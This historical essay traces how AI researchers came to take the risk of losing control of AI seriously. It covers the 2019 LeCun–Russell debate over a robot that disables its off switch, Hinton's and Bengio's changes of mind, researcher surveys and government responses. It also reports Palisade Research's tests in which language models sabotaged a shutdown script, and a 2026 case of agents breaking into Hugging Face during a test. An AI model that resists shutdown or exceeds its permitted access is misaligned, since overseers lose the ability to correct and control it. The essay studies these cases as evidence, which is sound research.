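In the autumn of 2019, several leading researchers argued about instrumental convergence in a public Facebook thread, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They held that people overestimate the threat from AI because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive any more than horns do.

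A commenter replied by raising instrumental convergence, giving the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market. Russell then gave a very small model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off first, with probability $p$, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1, leaving the person alone is worth $1-p$ on average and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button whenever $p$ is above zero, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

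LeCun said he understood this perfectly well, but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where engineers were brilliant enough to build the machine and stupid enough to give it such a goal. Each of his five replies depends on a further assumption.

| LeCun's reply | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no reason to stay on | The task has a definite end, and the robot is sure it has reached it |
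| Only very stupid people would leave out safeguards | Designers can think of the safeguards they need |
| Competent designers could add new terms to the goal later | The machine lets them |
| Machines are physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses | People notice the problem and attack in time |
| A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power | It does have similar power, and its own goal is right |

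The third reply largely assumes what Russell was disputing, that the machine would have no reason to protect its current goal.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the optimal solution. He said that people might retaliate, and that the robot could instead put a force field around its off switch and leave everyone alive. Russell answered that pressing the button to switch off the human was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that he also wanted to prevent robots that nobody could switch off.

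Adding a penalty to the model shows how far each side was right. If the robot incurs a penalty $c$ for pressing the button, it presses only when $p$ is greater than $c$. Zador's retaliation and LeCun's safeguards would both raise $c$. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, any penalty above 1 is enough to stop the robot, so LeCun is right that designers can easily prevent a harm they have thought of, but they also have to think of all the others. If the robot has 50 ways to disable the person, and the designers have an independent 2 per cent chance of overlooking each one, they have about a 64 per cent chance of overlooking at least one.

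Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who worked on ethics, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. Russell said that people did it all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that the company had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system, and LeCun as proof that people notice and correct such mistakes. Both inferences are reasonable. But Facebook's software had no means of resisting the change, so we can't tell from this example what a more capable machine would do.

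Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. The figure was an illustration, but a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 7.7 billion people amounts to 7.7 million expected deaths. Bengio didn't think such machines were imminent, but he thought it wasn't too early to start work. After 2022 he considered the problem much more urgent, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

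LeCun also doubted that there was much to discuss yet. He said existing systems weren't autonomous, and until somebody had the beginnings of a design for one that was, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell thought people didn't need to know how a future system would achieve its goals to see that a wrong goal gets more dangerous as the system gets better at achieving it.

Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that nobody could change. Bengio replied that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react. The two sides therefore disagreed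 mainly about whether correction would keep working, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

### A case for concern that kept changing

The people who were worried also changed their arguments in these years. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of the case in *Superintelligence*: the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, a sudden jump in their abilities, and the conclusion that a catastrophe is likely. Much of the case depends on the jump, because without it one machine is less likely to gain a decisive advantage, engineers can learn from their mistakes, and people would probably catch weaker machines trying and failing to hide bad goals.

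Later writers dropped some of these features. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the problem of goals but dropped the jump. They argued that people might gradually hand the economy over to machines with slightly wrong goals, until human values had little influence on the future. This is closer to what Butler feared in 1872 than to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Others worried about malicious users, wars between great powers, or competition that slowly wears away what people value. Adamczewski found that writers had generally worked out these newer arguments in less detail.

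This makes the delay harder to date, because a researcher who said in 2015 that she took AI risk seriously may have had different reasons from one who said so in 2019. The four-premise argument can accommodate the change, since it allows for machines overtaking people slowly, but its premise about correction needs a different defence. Sudden improvement would give people no second chance to correct the machines. If improvement is gradual, defenders of the premise have to argue instead that people will depend on flawed machines too heavily to give them up, or won't be able to repair them even after noticing the flaws.

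It is unclear how many people changed their minds. One reader of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* suggested that the community's membership had changed, since plenty of people in 2010 already thought bad users were the main danger but joined only later. Another thought that many people who worried about a sudden jump had never considered it likely, only likely enough to prepare for.

### Whether the field had recognised the reason by 2016

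David Krueger, who entered machine learning during the neural network boom that began in 2012, recalls that many colleagues were at first openly hostile to him or mocked him. By about 2016 they were polite. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own research. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He compares their response to the way people change the subject with a member of a cult. He connects the new politeness with *Concrete Problems* and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

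A memoir is probably the best source for this kind of change, because researchers don't publish papers about their lack of interest in a topic. Krueger can date his own experiences to within a year or two, and the order of the two stages is likely to be right. But he was writing in 2026 about conversations with people who happened to talk to him, so his account can't show what share of the field was indifferent, or that the paper caused the politeness. His memory for dates is also fallible. In an earlier instalment he implied that Russell spoke out after *Superintelligence* appeared, and he corrected this when he found the 2013 panel.

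The leaders of the AAAI had recognised the reason by the end of 2015. That December, the association's *AI Magazine* printed the open letter as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), in the same issue as the research priorities. The letter's ten named authors included Thomas Dietterich, the association's president, and both chairs of the 2009 panel. The December issue is a better date for this recognition than the letter's release in January, because the argument about survival appears only in the priorities.

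The same can't be said of machine learning researchers in general. Krueger's strangers had heard of the concern and didn't feel they needed an answer to it, much like the computer scientists who had ticked "negligible" on Michie's questionnaire in 1973. He also remembers colleagues dismissing Russell as representing an older kind of AI, so Russell's standing may not have mattered much to the people who were taking over the field. Etzioni did feel he needed to answer in 2016, but answered only the urgent claim. LeCun's five replies of 2019 are much clearer evidence that a leader of the newer research thought the argument about survival needed a rebuttal.

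By 2020 some researchers were willing to name the danger that the letter and *Concrete Problems* had left out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch, lists the 2015 priorities among related agendas and recommends Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine as further reading. But it shows only the views of two people who were already convinced. Turner's theorems on power-seeking, which he first posted two months after the Facebook exchange, are a better sign of wider recognition, because reviewers for NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, accepted them in 2021.

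## Changes of mind and official recognition, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023, Hinton and Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had publicly changed their minds about the danger of AI. LeCun, the third, had once worked with Hinton and had seen the same progress, but he was no more worried than before.

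### Hinton's new reason

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. According to Fortune (2023), he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He gave a shorter timescale and a new reason.

Hinton had thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. In a 2020 interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he said neural networks would eventually be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". Chatbots then improved faster than he expected. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, describes Hinton sending Fox News the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asking ChatGPT to explain the joke. He pointed out the space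 before "moron", and was astonished when ChatGPT answered that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

The new reason grew out of Hinton's last project at Google. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, and ordinary computers keep these as numbers. Hinton tried to build the weights into the physical properties of a chip, as in a brain. This design would use about 30 watts, compared with a megawatt for existing systems, but nobody could copy what one chip had learned onto another. He came to think, regretfully, that the digital design might be more powerful because its weights can be copied.

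Suppose $n$ copies of a network start with the same weights $w$ and each studies different data. Copy $i$ works out a change $\Delta w_i$ that would improve its answers, and every copy then adopts the average change:

$$w \leftarrow w+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta w_i.$$

Each copy has now learned from data it never processed. People can't share learning this way because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to use language. Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gives the rate of speech as 39 bits a second. Sending a change to a billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take about 13 years at that rate, but only about a sixth of a second over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second.

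In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) concluded that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. This supports the premise that machines may surpass people, but it doesn't show what goals such machines would have. Engineers had been copying weights and averaging changes to them for years, so Hinton could have worked out this reason for concern well before 2023. ChatGPT mainly gave him evidence of how much the advantage mattered.

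He also made the instrumental convergence argument. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports him saying that machines able to set their own subgoals would soon find that getting more control helps them achieve other goals. But in 2015, when Raffi Khatchadourian, profiling Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, asked him whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He told Bostrom at the same event that he expected nothing of the kind before 2070. So he seems to have accepted something like the conditional claim at least eight years before he raised the alarm.

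The 2015 profile also helps to check Hinton's memory. The New Statesman reports him as saying that he had long believed machine intelligence could not surpass the biological kind. Someone who believed this would hardly have given 2070 as the earliest date. He may have held different views at different times, or have been thinking of different kinds of machine, but the contemporary record suggests that he thought it was "way off" rather than impossible.

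Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Hinton thinks optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If he meant this seriously, his belief may depend less on the reasons for concern than he implies in his lectures. But temperament is a poor explanation of a sudden change of mind, unless his temperament changed at the same time.

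He declined to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, arguing that China wouldn't stop. A historian who dated acceptance by the letter's signatures would therefore miss the most famous convert.

### Why Bengio had not engaged earlier

Bengio's account is unusually useful because he wrote it within months of changing his mind and described what he had believed before. He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He says he understood the arguments about misaligned machines intellectually but hadn't absorbed what they meant for his own career. This agrees with what he wrote in the 2019 Facebook exchange, when he thought the problem was worth working on but not close.

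He gives several reasons for leaving it to others:

- He expected human-level machines to be decades or centuries away.
- The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.
- He thought society would gain a great deal from AI long before any danger arrived.
- He imagined that human-level machines would work quite differently from existing ones, so it seemed too early to design safety measures for them.

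When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had spent more than two years on his own method for closing that gap, but he believed GPT-4's designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and training. He now expected human-level machines in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, instead of in decades to centuries.

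His shorter forecast also weakened his last reason for waiting. If dangerous machines would resemble the ones already in his laboratory, researchers could start studying how to control them. The new forecast led him to read more about AI safety and look more closely at reasons that had been in print for years. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Time reports that Bengio took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Bengio thinks this was partly because researchers want to believe that their work is good for the world, and so find comfort in reassuring arguments. This plausibly describes his own experience, but we can't tell from it whether the reassuring arguments were wrong, because people who start AI safety institutes also want to believe that their work matters.

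He borrows a comparison from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Researchers can therefore agree on a probability and still disagree about whether it calls for action.

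### Why LeCun still disagrees

"I'm not scared of A.I.," LeCun told Rothman in 2023. He expected it to be fairly easy to give machines objectives that match ours, and repeated his 2019 view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He now attributed that desire to testosterone. Rothman thought of the spiders on Hinton's windows, which had spread their webs over the glass without wanting to dominate anyone. His example is a fair reply to the remark about testosterone, but it doesn't address LeCun's claim that designers can choose suitable objectives.

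His doubts about existing systems are more specific. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a cat can work out how to jump across the furniture to a high shelf, while no AI system of 2023 came close to learning such things so easily. In slides for talks that year he also argued that language models, which produce text one piece at a time, are bound to go astray. If each piece has an independent chance $e$ of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of $n$ pieces is right with probability

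$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e$ at 1 per cent, this is about 37 per cent for 100 pieces and less than 1 per cent for 500. The formula is correct, but it applies only if a system never notices and repairs a mistake. That has become less plausible. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI systems were by then solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which usually takes long chains of reasoning.

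LeCun hasn't given up the broader point. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He prefers machines that learn how the physical world behaves, plan their actions, and have basic objectives that engineers build in and training can't change. Engineers could perhaps add safeguards directly to such a machine, but they would still have to choose the right ones.

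In 2024 he also argued that nobody in 1925 could usefully have worked on the safety of passenger jets, because nobody had invented the jet engine. Engineers made flying safe, he said, by building aircraft and fixing what went wrong. This is a serious objection to starting early. But engineers can always ground an aircraft, so the comparison fails if an early accident with AI prevents people from fixing the next machine.

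In the same 2023 slides, LeCun called language models "not controllable". His lack of fear therefore depends heavily on the belief that such models will never become very capable, or that a better design will replace them first. Hinton and Bengio also think nobody knows how to control a very capable model, but they expect one soon, so their disagreement with LeCun is more about timing than the tone of the three suggests.

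### What the surveys found

The largest body of evidence on other researchers is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading machine learning conferences to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It defines such intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

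| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | about 20,000 |
| Replies, some partial | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | about 21% | 17% | about 14% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

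The median chance of disaster didn't change in seven years. The expected date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the first survey after ChatGPT's release. Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points, but AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had reported nearly all of this rise before ChatGPT's release. So researchers seem to have first become more willing to support safety work and later shortened their forecasts, without becoming more pessimistic about the outcome.

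The median can stay the same even when some answers rise sharply. If five people answer 1, 5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and the last two later move to 50 and 90, the median stays at 5 while the average rises from about 8 to 30. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked directly about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was again 5 per cent but the average was 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high figures.

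The wording also affects the answers. In 2022 some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and others the chance that it would do so because people couldn't control it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for the first. AI Impacts pointed out that different people had answered the two questions and that the median lay close to the divide between answers of 5 and 10 per cent, so the difference may have been chance.

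The forecasts differ much more. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys, and adds that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be over-represented.

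Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he refused. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions were written from the perspective of someone who already believed in existential risk, and that some asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. The complaint is fair if readers take the answers as unconditional forecasts. The questions are better suited to measuring what respondents believe would happen if such machine intelligence existed.

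His refusal also illustrates the problem of non-response. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The response rate was 14 per cent, so if 40 per cent of respondents held this view, the share of everyone invited who held it could in principle be anywhere from about 6 to 92 per cent. The true share is very unlikely to be near either end, but it would be about 23 per cent if those who didn't reply were half as likely to hold the view as those who did.

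AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a fourth round of the survey in 2024. AI Impacts published the survey responses only in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they can't show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026.

### What governments recognised and what they rejected

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the open letter of 2015, it explicitly mentioned extinction. It gave no argument, so people could sign it because they feared that AI would be used to engineer diseases, even if they did not fear machines that resist correction.

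António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded within two weeks. He said the developers' warnings were the loudest and the world must take them seriously, and he proposed steps towards governing AI globally. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the uniform judgement of experts, when they were deeply divided even about whether AI would transform society. Fisher and Severini are right about the division, but his speech is still good evidence of recognition, because he cited the warning as his reason for acting.

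Governments followed that autumn. On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It said that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and it mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It gave as a reason that people don't fully understand these models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict. This explanation is closer to Wiener's argument of 1960 than to Omohundro's of 2008, since it doesn't say that a machine would have a reason to resist control.

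The signatories also supported an international report on the science, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The 2025 report found that experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but disagreed greatly about the next several years. Some thought such a loss implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Governments had therefore commissioned a report that treated the reason for concern as serious without accepting the conclusion.

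By February 2025 some governments were losing interest in AI safety. That month the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. These are grounds for opposing regulation, but they don't address whether people could control very capable machines. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month.

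Official attention returned in 2026. That July another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the speed of development. In early September *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) described a survey of how officials and others weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against the need to deploy it. On 23 September, according to the Associated Press, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Six days later President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. His government recognised the concern enough to sign an accord, but it rejected the conclusion that somebody should slow the companies down.

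### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

Researchers could now test part of the argument directly. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next one. The model could find and change the shutdown script. In one version, the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown.

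In 100 runs with that instruction, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the script 12 times, o3 did so 7 times and o4-mini once. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did. Without the instruction, Gemini sabotaged it 9 times and Claude 3 times. A hundred runs give only a rough estimate, since 7 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 per cent. When Palisade later tested more models, the sabotage rate depended heavily on the wording and reached 97 per cent under some conditions.

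Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and read Gemini's reasoning. They concluded that it was trying to finish the problems because it treated them as its main task. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority. The researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions rather than a wish to survive.

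They were probably right about this, but the argument only ever required an unfinished task, which they found, and not a wish to survive. Their result is stronger evidence against the premise that correction may fail, since one clear sentence was enough to correct these models. The experiment can't show whether a much more capable model would obey the same sentence when nobody was testing it.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

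In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 700 agents took part in the break-in to solve a problem. No earlier event had shown so publicly how a machine can pursue a harmless task by harmful means. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of an article by that news agency, suggests that the summer may be remembered as the time when fears of catastrophe reached the public.

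But much of the public already had these fears. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, nine months before the disclosure. It found that 53 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought people were at least somewhat likely to lose control of it. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. The incidents may have made people pay more attention to these risks without greatly increasing the number who believed in them.

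Some experts did become more alarmed that September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Paul Christiano had earlier worried about people gradually losing control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term".

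Their main reasons seem to have been speed and preparation, much like Bengio's in 2023, rather than the Hugging Face attack. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Coxon argued that companies were approaching self-improving systems faster than safety research was advancing. Hubinger said that researchers had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, though he thought the risk from existing models was low. The same article reports that internal results had made Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, more confident that progress could continue into self-improvement. The attack may have made people more willing to listen, but confirming this would require asking them.

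Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, was more critical, saying in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. She has a point about the number. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, both expect humanity to survive, so its survival would hardly help us decide between them. It is easier to test the premises separately, as Palisade did.

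In the same article, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University argued that making a virus that could kill everyone would be extremely difficult even with a good design, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. This weakens one account of how extinction might happen, but machines could escape human control without making a virus. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports complaints from other critics that Bengio had talked about future catastrophes and neglected the harm that fake videos and chatbots were already doing. This criticism concerns how researchers divide their attention, so it is compatible with the conditional claim.

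### Conversion or new arrivals

Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds about AI risk by the time they spoke out in 2023, at the ages of 75 and 59, which counts against Planck's view that old scientists don't change their minds. Established colleagues also began working on AI safety. Sorensen reports that when Hinton advised students in Toronto to work on it, he named Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the professors Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud as people who were already doing so.

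But famous cases can't show how the rest of the field changed. The share of surveyed researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022, and the whole rise could have come from new arrivals. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 researchers in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022, so people on the first list made up at most 38 per cent of the second. Even if all of them were on the second list and their views hadn't changed, the overall figure would have reached 69 per cent if about 81 per cent of the newcomers wanted more priority for safety research, which is a high share but a possible one.

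Separating the two explanations requires asking the same people twice. The Harvard study that quotes the AI Impacts figures did this with the audience of a public event on AI risk. But this audience was a poor place to look for converts, because before the event the average attendee already gave extinction or severe disempowerment a probability of 50.5 per cent, about three times the average among AI researchers.

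*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The difference may reflect a larger change in opinion, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't show how many of the researchers who wanted faster progress in 2023 had changed their minds.

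## Which explanations of the delay fit the record

Almost any explanation can account for the fact that recognition took decades. A useful one also predicts who would take up the concern early, who would hold out and when the holdouts would change their minds, and we can test those predictions against the record. People have proposed at least seven explanations. Several could be true at once, and one that explains the delay in 1965 may not explain it in 2015.

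### Whether the danger was too distant

The simplest explanation is that dangerous machines were too far off to justify work on the risk. Ng and Etzioni said roughly this, and Bengio gives it as one of his reasons for not engaging with the risk before 2023. If it is right, concern should have been highest in the 1950s and 1960s, among the researchers who expected thinking machines soonest.

Those researchers expected rapid progress. Muehlhauser quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1957 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Some of their colleagues believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Simon, McCarthy and Minsky therefore had more reason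 than most people to worry, but none of them began research on control. Good, who expected a fully intelligent machine by 1978, asked for an association to study the danger but didn't get one.

A defender of the view that researchers were silent because human-level machines seemed far off can say that the forecasts were less confident than they sound. In his best-known prediction, made in 1960, Simon said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including maintaining the automatic systems. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported an estimate that machines would do little military thinking on their own before 1980. He guessed that people would work in partnership with computers for about 15 years before then, and added that the 15 "may be 10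 or 500". Grace points out that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys, and most of the researchers in Michie's survey expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. So the belief that such machines were far off may explain why the typical researcher was silent in 1972, but it doesn't explain why the optimists who ran the leading laboratories were silent too.

Even if human-level AI was far off, waiting made sense only if the safety work would be quick. If we treat the forecasts in Michie's survey as probabilities, which is crude, a safety programme started then would have had a 27 per cent chance of finishing too late if it needed 20 years, and a 59 per cent chance if it needed 50. Nobody at the time seems to have asked how long the work would take.

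The optimists may have had a different danger in mind. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) revisits Burck's 1964 feature for the magazine. Burck reported that researchers foresaw an era of intelligent problem-solving machines, and he feared that people would let the machines make their decisions, including moral ones. People who expected such machines soon would worry about resistance only if they already thought that machines might resist.

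The explanation fits the record better after 2014. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers in machine learning. Of these, 42 per cent agreed that AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Bengio became alarmed when his own forecast shortened, as the explanation predicts. But in the AI Impacts surveys, support for safety research rose well before the forecasts shortened, so something other than the forecasts must have changed.

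### What researchers learned from the AI winters

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, attended the AAAI conference in Phoenix in February 2016, where Bostrom gave a talk. Conitzer describes the audience's response in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others urged open-mindedness but didn't endorse his ideas. Most were indifferent and went back to work.

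Conitzer thinks the delay comes from the field's history. Early programs worked on toy examples and failed on real problems, so AI lost funding and respect, and researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Many people in machine learning stopped calling themselves AI researchers. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for *New Scientist*, Krueger also calls the main reasons "cultural and historical". He says that by 2012 several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

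If this account were right, researchers would have discussed the subject freely until about 1973 and then gone quiet. Those who had lived through an AI winter would have been the most reluctant to discuss it, and their reluctance would have faded as the field prospered.

The AI winters may explain why researchers stayed silent about losing control of the machines, but they can't explain how that silence began. Researchers had said very little about the risk even before 1973, when they were happy to predict human-level machines. After 1973 they went quiet about such machines, and in the boom of the early 1980s some older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

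The prediction about age fits the record less well. Hinton and Bengio, who had kept working on neural networks when most of the field dismissed the approach, were among the most prominent people to raise the alarm. The colleagues who mocked Krueger after 2012 worked in a booming field. They could have learned their caution from their supervisors, but if the winters can influence people who never experienced one, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the explanation.

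Caution about hype doesn't fully explain why researchers seem to have been comfortable with long-range predictions as long as they weren't alarming. A rule against speculating about the distant future should also have discouraged them from speculating that it was safe. Yet the AAAI's 2009 panel suggested reassuring the public, and Dietterich told the Phoenix audience that he doubted an intelligence explosion would happen.

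### Fiction and outsiders

Embarrassment at being associated with futurists and science fiction would explain the delay better. The 2009 panel's report attributed the views it doubted to "futurists and science-fiction authors" (quoted in Yampolskiy 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). Krueger says that when the concern came back from outside the field, researchers were too quick to call the outsiders ignorant and their worries science fiction. Conitzer says his colleagues were tired of seeing the Terminator beside every other news story about AI.

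If this was the main obstacle, insiders should have had much more success with the same argument. But before 1990 the people making it were usually insiders, and they had no more success. Turing and Minsky helped to found AI, Wiener founded a neighbouring field, and Good had worked with Turing.

Distrust of outsiders can't explain the delay, as the 1972 meeting on Lake Como shows most clearly. Powell found that Michie chose Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine as material for the meeting. Michie and Good had been close friends as wartime code-breakers, so the argument reached ten leading members of the field and its related industries with an insider's recommendation. Michie later asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried to arrange further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He failed each time, partly because he couldn't get enough participants.

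The meeting may even have had too few outsiders. The director of the villa thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. The group's only member from outside computing and related industries was a director of the Bank of Scotland who took a personal interest in machine intelligence.

After 2000 the explanation fits much better, because by then the main writers on the subject were outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. This separation may have been a cause of the field's indifference as well as an effect. Writers whom academic journals ignore tend to start their own forums, and academics are then even less likely to read them.

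Field ran a small experiment that bears on this. He randomly gave each respondent one of four texts to read:

- a passage by Russell;
- a warning about several technologies by Bill Joy, a computer scientist;
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI;
- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

Readers rated Russell's passage as the most convincing, as one would expect if they trust insiders more. But none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The texts also made different arguments, so we can't tell whether readers found Russell's passage more convincing because of his reputation or his reasoning.

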